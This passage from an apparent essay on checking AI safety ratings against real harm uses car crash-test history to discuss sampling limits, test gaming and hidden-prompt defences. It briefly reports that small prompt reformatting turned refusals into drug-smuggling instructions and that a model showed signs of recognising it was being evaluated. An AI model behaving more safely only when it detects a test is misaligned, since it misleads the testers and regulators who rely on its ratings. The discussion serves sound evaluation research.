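| Unrated | 343 | 411 | 473 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Two stars | 55 | 80 | 91 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Three stars | 68 | 59 | 140 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Four stars | 20 | 11 | 28 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

In the three-star group, for example, 127 drivers died or suffered severe injuries, compared with 208 in the cars they hit. Part of this advantage came from weight, because a heavier car's speed changes less in a collision. The three-star cars weighed 190 kg more on average than the two-star cars, and every 100 kg changed the risk by about 7%. The last column removes the effect of weight, to match a crash test against a fixed barrier.

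Lie and Tingvall conclude that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than two-star or unrated cars. The last column shows a smaller advantage over two-star cars, 16% for three-star cars and 21% for four-star cars. The corresponding advantages over unrated cars are 23% and 29%. A straight line fitted to the adjusted figures gives a 12% lower risk of severe or fatal injury for each additional star.

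Cars with more stars did not have a lower risk of minor injury. *Comparison of Euro NCAP Test Results with Folksam Car Model Safety Ratings*, by Lie, Kullgren and Tingvall, found a likely reason by adding claims from the Swedish insurer Folksam, which describe injuries in more detail than police reports do. The average risk that an injury would kill or permanently disable someone fell by 7% per star, or by 26% per star with whiplash left out. Police usually record whiplash as a minor injury, though it can disable people for life, and Euro NCAP's tests did not yet cover it. The stars tracked the injuries that the tests measured. Similarly, a chatbot's rating based on fraud and self-harm may not show how good its medical advice is.

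Euro NCAP added a rear-impact test in 2009. Two later Swedish comparisons put five-star cars against two-star cars, and the second, by Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues, in *Developments in car crash safety* (2019), drew on 202,360 two-car crashes. The table shows how much lower the risk was in five-star cars:

| Outcome | Earlier comparison | 2019 update |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 10% ± 2.5 | – |
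| Serious or fatal injury | 23% ± 8 | 22% ± 4 |
| Death | 68% ± 32 | 40% ± 16 |
| Permanent impairment | – | 42% ± 4 |

The figures for serious injuries agree closely. The figures for deaths look very different, but their margins of error overlap, so they don't show that the star ratings had become less informative. Deaths are the most important outcome but the hardest to measure, because few drivers die even in a large set of crashes.

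### Trucks, women and single models

American results are more mixed. Harless and Hoffer (2007), in *Do laboratory frontal crash test programs predict driver fatality risk?*, compared versions of the same model line that NHTSA had tested at different times. One line tends to attract similar drivers, so this comparison helps separate the vehicle's effect from the driver's. Among cars, versions with one to four stars had much higher driver death rates than versions with five. Among trucks, better ratings did not predict lower driver death rates. According to *Study Says Crash Tests Predict Driver Fatality Risk in Cars* (2007), a summary from the researchers' university, trucks with the worst rating even had lower driver death rates on average than trucks with the best.

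Harless and Hoffer also reviewed earlier studies and found that ratings generally predicted deaths in crashes that closely resembled the test, but predicted them poorly or not at all in other crashes. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) shows this pattern for the American insurers' test. In head-on crashes, the odds of a driver's death were about 74% lower in a vehicle rated good than in one rated poor, with confidence limits of 28% and 91%. In two-vehicle crashes more broadly, the odds were 34% lower, a difference that could have been due to chance. When Congress directed NHTSA to check its scores against deaths on the road, the agency also used head-on collisions, where a link was most likely to appear.

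A good rating may also mean less harm on average but not for every group of people. Fu and Lee (2022), in *Relationship between Vehicle Safety Ratings and Drivers' Injury Severity*, studied 14,762 drivers in two-vehicle crashes in Maryland. Women were more likely than men to suffer serious injuries in cars with the same number of stars. A higher overall or frontal rating reduced women's risk by only about 5% on average, with large differences between individuals, and they conclude that these ratings do not inform women adequately. An AI tester should therefore check ratings against harm separately for each language, because a good rating could mean less harm for Indonesian speakers but have no link to harm for Javanese speakers.

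A buyer cannot use these results to infer one model's death rate from its stars. Lie and Tingvall had only 59 severe crashes involving four-star cars, far too few to divide by model, and they warn that their result doesn't prove that an individual car's score predicts anything. The correlation may exist because companies that care about safety do well both in tests and on the road. If so, a car built mainly to pass the test could score well without being safer on the road. Similarly, even if good ratings correlated strongly with less harm across forty chatbots, the bank in Surabaya could not conclude that its own chatbot is safe.

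### Does one prompt predict the next?

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that crash testing is a poor model for AI regulation. In its example, a car that protects its driver at 100 km/h should also do so at lower speeds. Engineers know which quantities determine the outcome of a crash, including the car's speed and construction, so they can learn about milder crashes from one test. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a language model's answer depends on the prompt. If a model refuses one request, a tester can't say which others it will refuse.

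Stanovsky and colleagues took 160 dangerous requests, wrote each in 20 formats with the same harmful content, and sent them all to 11 models. Changing a few capital letters or the wording of the introduction was sometimes enough to turn a refusal into instructions for smuggling drugs. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5% between formats, and for Mixtral 8x7B by as much as 20%. The researchers conclude that approval based on such tests will certify unsafe systems, and would rather have regulators require human oversight of every high-risk use.

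The experiment is good evidence against trusting a single refusal. It is weaker evidence against trusting averages, because a tester can vary the format too and publish the spread of results.

Crash physics also guarantees less than the example suggests. Lie and Tingvall found no sign that Euro NCAP's high test speeds had led makers to build cars that did better in severe crashes but worse in mild ones, as some people had feared. However, they could check only crashes between 90% and 110% of average severity. Physics guarantees even less across different types of crash. Nobody could have predicted the Citroën ë-C3's poor frontal result from its good side-crash result.

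More importantly, researchers got the figure of 12% per star by counting injured drivers, which they could have done without knowing how a car crumples. People could check AI ratings in the same way without a theory of language models. The objection still has force, because physics made it plausible that crash ratings would work before any records existed, and AI testers have no comparable theory to start from. They also have less time, since the first Swedish study used six years of crashes and a chatbot may have a new base model within months.

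### No failures in 3,000 conversations

Random sampling can fill part of the gap. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 conversations at random from everything people asked a chatbot last month, and reviewers find no dangerous answer. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a result this clean is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3 / 3000 = 0.1%

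The calculation assumes only that the conversations are independent and come from the kind of use the tester wants to describe, so it is valid however the model produces its answers.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends multiplying the limit on the failure rate by the number of conversations. With ten million conversations a day, a limit of 0.1% still allows 10,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to 100 failures a day, the tester would need about 300,000 conversations without a failure.

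Kaur (2026) uses the same mathematics in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* to reply to people who consider safety tests nearly worthless. If a failure happens in 1% of cases, 299 clean answers make it unlikely that the tester has missed it. If it happens in one case in 10,000, the tester needs almost 30,000 clean answers. A test of ordinary size therefore provides good evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones.

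The limit also depends on the reviewers. If they notice only half of all dangerous answers, a clean result allows a rate of 0.2%. Similar conversations provide less information too. Suppose the 3,000 conversations came from 300 people, ten from each, and the results for one person had a correlation of 0.1. A standard correction that Kaur describes divides the sample by

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

which leaves the equivalent of about 1,580 independent conversations and raises the limit to roughly 0.19%.

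A list of prompts written for a test, such as the 2,514 Indonesian ones, isn't a random sample of use. A model that passes every prompt on the list could still fail often elsewhere, unless the tester can show how the failure rates on the list and elsewhere are related. Kaur compared two well-known English prompt sets with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On a measure of similarity, the test prompts scored more than three times as high against each other as against the real requests.

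### People who look for the failure

Attackers break the sampling assumption because they choose their prompts. Suppose one conversation in ten million contains a trick that always makes a chatbot explain how to empty someone else's bank account. A sample of 3,000 conversations will almost certainly miss it. Then someone posts the trick in a group chat, and 5,000 people try it the next day. The tester's limit was correct for last month's conversations, but it may not hold now that the trick is more common.

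A larger random sample would help little. The tester has to hire people to search for such tricks and count their attempts differently. As Kaur points out, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, has made one attempt and should not count it as a hundred independent trials.

A failed attack is stronger evidence that a model is safe if the attack works on most unsafe models and few safe ones. If it would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine (0.9 / 0.1). If it would instead succeed against 85% of safe models, a failure reduces those odds by only a third. Testers can estimate the success rate on unsafe models by running the attack on a model they know to be vulnerable. The rate on safe models is harder to estimate, because they would need models they know to be safe.

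### The nearest AI studies

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the published safety scores of a range of AI products with the harm their users suffered, as the Swedish crash studies did for cars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how systems behave in real use. A few studies have begun to measure this gap.

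The closest equivalent for AI models comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, removed the last answer and had a new, unreleased model write a replacement. A model judge counted several kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers. After the new model's release, the same judge examined its real conversations, so the researchers could compare the predicted misbehaviour with what actually occurred. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

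The study covered kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. Predictions from OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts were right 54% of the time on the same categories, barely better than chance. That should worry anyone who bases a rating on difficult prompts, although the comparison covers only one company's models and only forbidden content.

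OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 and that the method can't measure behaviour rarer than one case in 200,000 messages. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. Across all 20 categories, assuming that the previous model's rates would continue worked about as well as the forecasts. The study compares judged answers with other judged answers, and nobody checked whether a user had come to harm.

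Outsiders can try the method with WildChat, a public collection of chats that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average and identified the better of two models 64% of the time. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports errors about 37 times as large for behaviour linked to tools and longer tasks. A tester in Surabaya would need a similar collection in Javanese and have to check it against real use before trusting it.

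Two medical studies tested how well people did with chatbots, as well as how well the chatbots answered. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain invented medical situations and randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or their usual sources. On their own, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, and the group without a chatbot did better. Some users left out important symptoms, and others ignored correct suggestions. The chatbots' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with them, and simulated patients were a poor substitute for real participants. The models are now old, and nobody in the study was ill. Still, the study shows that a model's safe answer to a complete question can be a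 poor guide to what happens when a worried person leaves out some of the details.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to treat real patients with an AI assistant and 51 to treat them without it, across 16 Kenyan clinics. Experts judged the treatment plans made with the assistant to be better. But treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the assistant group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, with a range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial could therefore have missed a modest benefit, and it was too small to detect rare harms. It compared one assistant with none, so it doesn't show whether a higher-scoring assistant would have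 been safer.

Regulators' records provide less direct evidence. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* reports that makers were more likely to recall AI medical devices in the United States if the devices lacked clinical performance studies. But the study doesn't show whether devices with better scores do less harm, because it compares devices with and without published tests and counts recalls rather than injuries.

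### What a proper study would need

Before comparing a score with harm, researchers should check that the score measures one thing and still separates products. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined HELM Safety, a public ranking based on several prompt sets. On three of the four sets about refusing harmful requests, the 81 models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average, which leaves few differences between models to compare with harm. On the fourth, separate scores for direct requests, requests inside a longer text and requests for copyrighted material predicted the models' answers better than one overall score. A validation study should compare fraud scores with fraud losses and self-harm scores with self-harm, because a combined score could hide a real link or suggest a false one.

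The study then needs records of harm. Police record a fatal crash whatever the car's rating, but people who lose money after following a chatbot's advice may blame themselves or never tell the company. Popular or controversial products also attract more complaints. Researchers would do better to use records kept for another reason, such as a bank's fraud cases or a clinic's return visits, and to decide beforehand which cases count. Each record needs the date, the language and the chatbot's version so that researchers can match the case to a rating.

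Counts of harm mean little without data on exposure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety tests and proposes multiplying the share of requests a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. In its example, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm requests and 15.2% of sexual ones, which made up 0.05% and 5.93% of real requests. Per 100,000 requests, that is about one unrefused self-harm request and 900 unrefused sexual ones. (The paper gives about 120 for sexual content, which doesn't match its own inputs.) The failure rates differ by a factor of seven, but the numbers of unrefused requests differ by a factor of about 800. Even so, one bad answer about self-harm may do far more damage than hundreds about sexual content.

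Finally, the users have to be comparable. A researcher can imitate the Swedish pairs by sending the same real request to two chatbots and counting the cases in which only one fails. This compares the answers fairly, but it can't show their consequences, because a customer receives only one of them. To compare consequences, a bank could randomly assign its customers to one of two chatbots that are already on the market and have different ratings, and stop the trial early if one group fares clearly worse.

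Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose that 0.20% of customers with the lower-rated chatbot lose money to fraud within three months, and that the higher-rated one would reduce this to 0.14%. The bank would need about 74,000 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Agweyu and colleagues likewise report that detecting modest differences in rare events would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

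One trial would still compare only two products, which differ in many ways besides their ratings. To test the rating itself, researchers need many products at each rating level, as the Swedish studies had. In Kenya, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, have already compared five models on 507 locally written cases, and several members of that team also ran the clinic trial. If clinics used several of these models and recorded patient outcomes, the team could compare those outcomes with the models' scores within one country.

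Smaller markets will struggle to collect enough cases alone. Lie and colleagues noted that even Sweden, with its national crash records, needed a very long time to gather reliable data, and Lie and Tingvall suggested that European countries merge their data. Banks and clinics in several countries could pool their AI records if they agreed on what counts as an incident and kept the results for each language separate.

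## Guarding against products tuned for the test

A rating that predicts harm well can stop doing so once companies start working towards it. Gaming means improving a test result without a matching improvement in safety. A company can improve only what the tester measures, submit a specially prepared sample, or advertise a good result selectively, as Chery did in South Africa when it used the ratings of other cars. A tester can expose selective advertising fairly easily by printing the exact version tested next to the grade. Selective improvement and special samples are harder to spot because the tester's measurements are correct.

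### Seven SUVs crashed on the other side

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) introduced a crash test in which only a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 64 km/h. It imitates a front corner hitting a tree or another car, and it is hard because the barrier misses most of the structure that normally absorbs an impact. Most models did badly at first. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 carmakers then changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these earned the top grade, "good".

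IIHS had tested only the driver's side, because cars always have a driver but often carry no passenger. In 2016 its researchers ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side grades. The table shows the grades they would have earned. Intrusion is how far the crash pushes the car's structure into the space where people sit.

| SUV | Passenger's side | Compared with the driver's side |
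|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good | Slightly more intrusion |
| Buick Encore | Acceptable | Same structure, but the dummy's head slid between two airbags |
| Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Much more intrusion |
| Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 25 cm more intrusion, and a door pillar tore off |
| Subaru Forester | Marginal | Much more intrusion |
| Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 33 cm more intrusion, and the door opened |

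With the bumper covers off, engineers could see that the RAV4 and the Rogue had different structures on the two sides, but the Forester and the CX-5 looked the same on both. The makers of those two had probably used a stronger material or a few extra millimetres of metal on the driver's side, which nobody can see from outside. A visual inspection would have missed two of the four SUVs with large differences between the sides.

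Some of the differences have innocent explanations. The parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's footwell, and the small gaps in the Tucson and the CR-V could be normal variation between crashes. But two more crashes suggest that incentives mattered. The researchers ran an older test, in which 40% of the front hits the barrier, on the passenger's side of a RAV4 and a CR-V, and both did well. Programmes in countries that drive on the left run the older test on the opposite side, so a maker that sells worldwide has a reason to strengthen both sides. The newer test did not give makers the same reason, because only IIHS ran it at the time.

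The makers had not cheated. David Zuby, then IIHS's chief research officer, said the institute had encouraged them to fix the driver's side first if that meant improving more cars sooner. Still, a buyer could easily have assumed that a "good" rating also covered the front passenger. More than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014.

### How quickly makers responded

IIHS began rating the passenger's side in October 2017, 16 months after publishing the study and saying it might do so. To win its highest award for 2018, a car needed at least an acceptable rating on that side. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reports that, in the first round, ten cars were rated good, one acceptable and two marginal. No car's structure was rated marginal or poor. The main remaining problem was that airbags did not reliably protect the passenger's head.

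These were mid-size cars, so they may already have been better than the small SUVs before anyone announced a rating. A closer comparison came in April 2018, when five of seven newly tested small SUVs earned a good grade, according to Automotive Fleet's *IIHS Crash-Tests Compact SUVs for Passenger Safety* (2018). The Ford Escape got a poor grade, with twice as much intrusion at one door pillar as in the driver-side test and a side curtain airbag that didn't deploy.

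The RAV4, the worst performer in 2016, earned a good grade on both sides after Toyota redesigned it for 2019, according to Automotive Fleet's *Toyota's 2019 RAV4 Grabs Top Safety Award* (2019). The Forester kept its marginal grade through the 2018 model year. Some makers improved new models within a year or two, while others apparently waited for the next redesign.

Cars already on the road change much more slowly. IIHS's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* (2019) estimates that six years after the driver-side test began, only 14% of vehicles registered in the United States had a good grade in it. A company that runs a chatbot can release a fixed version to every customer on the same day, so an AI tester can reasonably expect fixes to reach users faster.

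### A notch in the door

Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that specialises in small cars, went further than improving only what was tested and altered the test cars themselves. For side-impact tests, it cut a notch into the plastic lining of the front doors, which the cars it sold did not have. According to Insurance Journal's *Toyota-Subsidiary Daihatsu Rigged Safety Tests for 88,000 Cars* (2023), the notch reduced the risk that the lining would break with a sharp edge when the side airbag went off.

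These tests were for type approval, not star ratings. Daihatsu developed the cars and got them through the tests. Toyota then used the results to apply for approval and sold most of the cars under its own name.

In April 2023 an employee's report reached Daihatsu's management. WHBL, an American broadcaster, described it as a whistleblower report. Daihatsu (2023) interviewed staff, inspected vehicles and confirmed the allegation on 28 April. By the end of March it had sold 88,123 affected cars:

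- 76,289 were Toyota Yaris Ativs, made in Thailand and Malaysia and sold mainly in Thailand, the Gulf states and Mexico.
- 11,834 were Perodua Axias, made and sold in Malaysia.

The problem also affected the Toyota Agya, which Daihatsu planned to build in Indonesia for Ecuador, and one unnamed model in development. Daihatsu told the authorities and stopped shipments in the countries that had approved the cars.

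Daihatsu also repeated the tests with the proper door linings, and the cars passed. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but an outside body confirmed it for the Yaris Ativ. *After April's Daihatsu fiasco* (Hans, 2023) reports that the Belgian testing agency Vincotte ran a new test in May while Thai officials watched. The car met the UN side-impact standard with its normal lining, so Toyota didn't have to recall it.

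More cases followed in May, when Daihatsu admitted that it had reused the results of a left-side pole crash test for the right side of two hybrid models sold in Japan, the Daihatsu Rocky and the Toyota Raize. The rules required a test of each side. IMPO's *Toyota Discloses Improper Crash Tests at Daihatsu Subsidiary* reports that 22,329 of these cars were Rockys.

Daihatsu had by then appointed an outside committee to investigate. On 20 December 2023 the committee reported another 174 irregularities in 25 kinds of test, which brought the total affected to 64 models and three engines. Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023) describes airbag tests in which Daihatsu used a different electronic control unit from the one in production cars. One model may also have broken a rule on doors unlocking after a side crash. Daihatsu suspended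 shipments of every model it was making.

The oldest case of cheating dated from 1989. Osaki's *Toyota subsidiary to halt all shipments over rigged safety tests* reports that Makoto Kaiami, chair of the investigating committee, blamed tight schedules and intense pressure to pass crash tests at the first attempt, since each failure destroyed another car and cost money. The committee also found that managers lacked expertise and that nobody would have detected the cheating.

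Most of the cars seem to have been legal anyway. Japan's transport ministry later checked a group of discontinued models and found that all but three complied, according to Daihatsu's *Regarding the Publication of the Verification Results of Standard Conformity*. In 2024 Toyota, Daihatsu's parent company, disclosed that it had also tested seven of its own models with methods that differed from government standards.

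### An independent test of the same car

ASEAN NCAP published a rating of the Toyota Vios, the Malaysian name for the Yaris Ativ, in September 2023. ASEAN NCAP's *The 2023 Toyota Vios Achieved 5-Star Under the 2021-2025 Protocol* (2023) praises Toyota's commitment to safety and does not mention Daihatsu. The car had recently launched and was one of the region's most popular models, so ASEAN NCAP might well have tested it even if there had been no scandal.

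The detailed results are worse than the five stars suggest. ASEAN NCAP's *Toyota Vios (2023)* (2023) gives the car 6.64 of 8 points for the side crash and calls the driver's chest protection weak. Hans points out that two comparable Hondas got all 8 points under the same rules. Nothing links the weak chest protection to the door lining. But the independent test gave buyers who looked beyond the stars information about side crashes that a legal pass could not.

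The test car came from Toyota's local assembly plant, and officials from Malaysia's transport department and police watched the crash. Witnesses can confirm that a laboratory ran a crash properly, but they may not notice an altered door lining. Buying the car anonymously or picking it at random, as other crash testers do, protects better against such changes.

### What a tester can accept from a developer

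The Yaris Ativ would have passed without the notch. Daihatsu's staff apparently cheated to avoid the risk and expense of a second attempt. A company may therefore cheat on a test even when its product is good enough to pass, and a tester who checks only suspicious-looking products will miss such cases.

Refusing all data from makers would be expensive, and IIHS accepts some. If a car has a good driver-side grade, the maker can submit video and measurements from its own passenger-side crash test, and IIHS staff assign the passenger-side grade. This lets IIHS rate more cars than it has time to crash. IIHS repeats some of the tests as a check.

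An AI tester could let developers run its published prompts on their own models, then repeat some of the tests on the public product. If it repeats one submission in five, chosen at random, a developer that doctors the results for four products has a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of having at least one of them retested. Because AI tests are cheap to repeat, the tester could check every submission that leads to a top rating.

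### Training on the test

AI developers can train a model on a test's published prompts so that it improves only on what is tested. They may do this by accident, because they collect text from the internet in bulk and may pick up a published test. Azmi and colleagues greatly reduced Sailor2's unsafe answers by training it on prompts from the same collection as the test. They did this openly as an experiment, but a developer could do the same before its model is rated and announce the improvement.

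Training on prompts similar to a test's can also raise a model's score, even if the developer has never seen the test itself. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a public site where people enter a request and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The site uses these votes to score each model. The researchers fine-tuned models with a fixed amount of training and varied the share of the data that came from the site. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test that closely tracks the site's ranking, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but performance on other tasks improved little.

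The site also gave some developers far more of this data than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. One reason is that a developer whose model runs on its own servers sees every prompt visitors send it. Developers in smaller markets would be at a similar disadvantage if a tester gave early access or sample prompts only to large companies.

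### Twenty-seven private entries

Chatbot Arena also had a problem with specially selected samples. Singh and colleagues found that some companies could test several private versions of a model and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even when every entry is the same model, because each score includes some luck. The researchers showed this by secretly entering one model twice. It scored 1,052 under one name and 1,069 under the other, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

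The margins of error on the two identical entries, about 21 points either way, imply a typical random error of about 11 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best of N identical entries will on average beat the model's true score by these amounts:

| Private entries | Expected gain in typical errors | Expected gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
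| 27 | 2.0 | 22 |

If the versions really differ, the developer can gain more by choosing the one that voters like best. The researchers couldn't see the scores of Meta's private entries, so they don't know how much Meta gained. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes with Meta and has its own models on the site. The double entry is still strong evidence because it required no assumptions about anyone's motives.

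Meta's published entry caused the larger scandal. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many people assumed it was the model they could download. The downloadable version gave shorter answers with fewer emojis. According to a social media post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, the downloadable version ranked 32nd.

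The site's operators released more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge for themselves. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, they wrote that Meta should have been clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. This customisation resembles the notch in Daihatsu's doors, except that Meta disclosed part of the difference in the model's name.

The site, now called Arena, has since changed its rules. Under its policy, updated on 30 April 2026, a developer must confirm in writing that a model tested before release is identical to the one it will release (Arena, 2026). The public must get access within two weeks of the score's publication. If the released model is different, Arena removes it from the ranking until it has tested the public version.

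Developers can still test several versions privately. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score and suggested a limit of three versions per developer at a time. Arena's operators replied that they planned instead to state explicitly that all developers may test several versions, and argued that the selection bias fades quickly. New votes after release can correct a lucky score, but they can't correct for a developer choosing a version that pleases voters but is no better in other ways. A safety tester could avoid the problem by giving each developer one official attempt per version and publishing every result.

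### Untested languages and models that recognise a test

A language the tester leaves out is like the passenger's side of a car that is crash-tested only on the driver's side. If a rating covers Indonesian and Javanese, a developer has little commercial reason to pay for safety work in Sundanese. Safety work in the tested languages may still help Sundanese speakers. Sailor2's training in formal Indonesian also made it safer in Sundanese, whereas extra steel on one side of a car does little for the other. But Hawkins and colleagues saw models become safer in one language and less safe in another. A large gap between tested and untested languages is therefore a reason to investigate, but doesn't by itself prove that anyone tuned the model for the test.

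Some AI models also show signs of recognising a test, which a car cannot do. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report published with the model, found increased signs that the model recognised it was being evaluated. A model that behaves more carefully when it recognises a test could get a better rating than it deserves, even if its developer never intended this.

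### Hidden questions, ordinary accounts and random languages

The first protection is to keep some prompts secret and replace them regularly. Most of the cost is labour. If a native speaker needs 15 minutes to write and check a prompt, 500 prompts take 125 hours in each language. Replacing a quarter of them every six months takes about 31 hours each time.

Once a tester sends hidden prompts to a chatbot that runs on the company's servers, the company has them. The tester should assume the company can train on them, and use new prompts for the next full test. Open-weight models are easier to test repeatedly because the tester can run them on its own computers, where the developer doesn't see the prompts.

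Secrecy also makes a rating harder to dispute. Car makers can read every detail of a crash test in advance, but an AI developer with a bad result cannot see the hidden prompts and will reasonably ask whether they were fair. The tester can publish the topics and scoring rules beforehand, let outside reviewers read the hidden prompts under a confidentiality agreement, and release prompts once it has retired them.

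Unannounced tests through ordinary accounts make it harder for a company to give the tester a special version. They may also make a test harder for the model to detect, provided the prompts read like messages from real customers. The main drawback is that these tests are slow. At the pace Wang and colleagues used for consumer apps, 500 prompts take about ten hours per product and language. The tester also has to pay for phone numbers and subscriptions, and for legal advice if the company's terms of use forbid such tests. Spreading the prompts over several accounts and days makes them less conspicuous but takes even longer.

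Random choice of language deals with neglected languages. Suppose a chatbot supports eight local languages besides the national one, and its developer has done no safety work in three of them. If the tester draws two of the eight at random, the chance of missing all three neglected languages is

(5 / 8) × (4 / 7) ≈ 0.36

The chance of missing them in both of two independent rounds is about 13%. The tester should draw the languages only after the developer has fixed the version for testing. It needs prompts and reviewers ready in all eight languages, which costs much more than preparing two, but it pays for testing and judging only in the two it draws. The tester should add the drawn languages to those most customers use, since speakers of Javanese need a rating every time.

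### Comparing public and hidden scores

A tester that has both public and hidden prompts can detect tuning by comparing a model's scores on the two. Suppose it writes 1,000 Indonesian prompts and splits them at random into two sets of 500. It publishes one set in January and keeps the other secret. In July it tests two chatbots on both sets, along with an open-weight model that came out before January and so can't have been trained on either set.

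| Product | Unsafe answers, public set | Unsafe answers, hidden set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older open-weight model | 60 (12%) | 65 (13%) | 1 point |
| Chatbot A | 40 (8%) | 47 (9.4%) | 1.4 points |
| Chatbot B | 20 (4%) | 55 (11%) | 7 points |

The older model's results show that the hidden prompts are about as hard as the public ones. Without those results, B's developer could claim that the tester had kept the hardest prompts for the hidden set.

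Chatbot B gave unsafe answers to 75 of the 1,000 prompts, or 7.5%. If it were equally safe on both sets, the typical random variation in the gap would be

√(0.075 × 0.925 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 percentage points. Its gap is about four times that, which is very unlikely to be luck. A's gap of 1.4 points is well within the normal range.

B looks twice as safe as A on the public prompts. On the hidden prompts it is slightly worse than A, but the 1.6-point difference could be due to chance. Under the star limits from the five-language example, B would get five stars on the public set and three on the hidden set, while A would get four on either.

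The tester should base both ratings on the hidden set. It can publish B's gap and ask the developer to explain it, but the gap alone isn't enough evidence to accuse anyone of cheating. The developer may have collected the public prompts by accident, or a supplier may have trained on them without telling the developer.

A small gap doesn't clear a developer either. If the company recognised the tester's accounts and sent their messages to a safer model, B would have done well on both sets. Comparing scores also doubles the number of answers the tester has to collect and judge. The tester could save money by comparing only 200 prompts from each set at first and running the full comparison where the gap looks large, but a sample that small would often miss a gap of three or four points.

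### Whistleblowers and withdrawn ratings

An employee may know things that no outside test can show, for example, that a training file contains the tester's prompts or that the app treats certain accounts differently. At Daihatsu, an employee's report started the investigation that uncovered irregularities going back 34 years.

A small testing organisation can set up a secure way for employees and contractors at AI companies to contact it. The software may be cheap, but the tester also needs someone trustworthy to read the messages and a lawyer who knows local employment and secrecy laws. In a smaller market, only five people may have worked on a chatbot's safeguards, so even an anonymous report can reveal who wrote it. The tester should use a report to decide what to test or which records to request, and publish only what it can confirm in other ways.

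The final measure is to withdraw the rating. A tester can't stop shipments, but it can remove a grade that a company uses in its advertising. Arena's rule is worth copying because it requires no proof of intent. If the public version differs from the tested one, the result no longer applies. The tester could then suspend the rating and test again, as it did with the bank's chatbot in Surabaya. For deliberate deception, it could also bar the company from submitting its own data for a year or two.

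Withdrawing a rating can lead to a lawsuit that costs more than the test did, so the tester needs a written rule, a dated record of every version and a short period for the company to respond. Withdrawal also takes information away from customers. Publishing three stars for chatbot B, with the reason for the change, would help them more than leaving the rating blank.

### When tuning for the test is welcome

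Ratings are meant to make companies change their products. If the test measures the right thing, a company that works hard to pass it will protect people better. IIHS's newer back-seat test is a good example.

For decades, the main frontal crash test run by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) had a dummy only in the driver's seat. Makers improved the structure, belts and airbags that protected people in front, and the back seat fell behind. Michigan Public's *Back seats aren't as safe as they should be* (2026) reports that injury data eventually showed a 46% higher risk of death in the back than in the front. IIHS added a rear dummy in 2022, and the Hyundai Sonata got the lowest grade in 2023 because it protected people in the back poorly.

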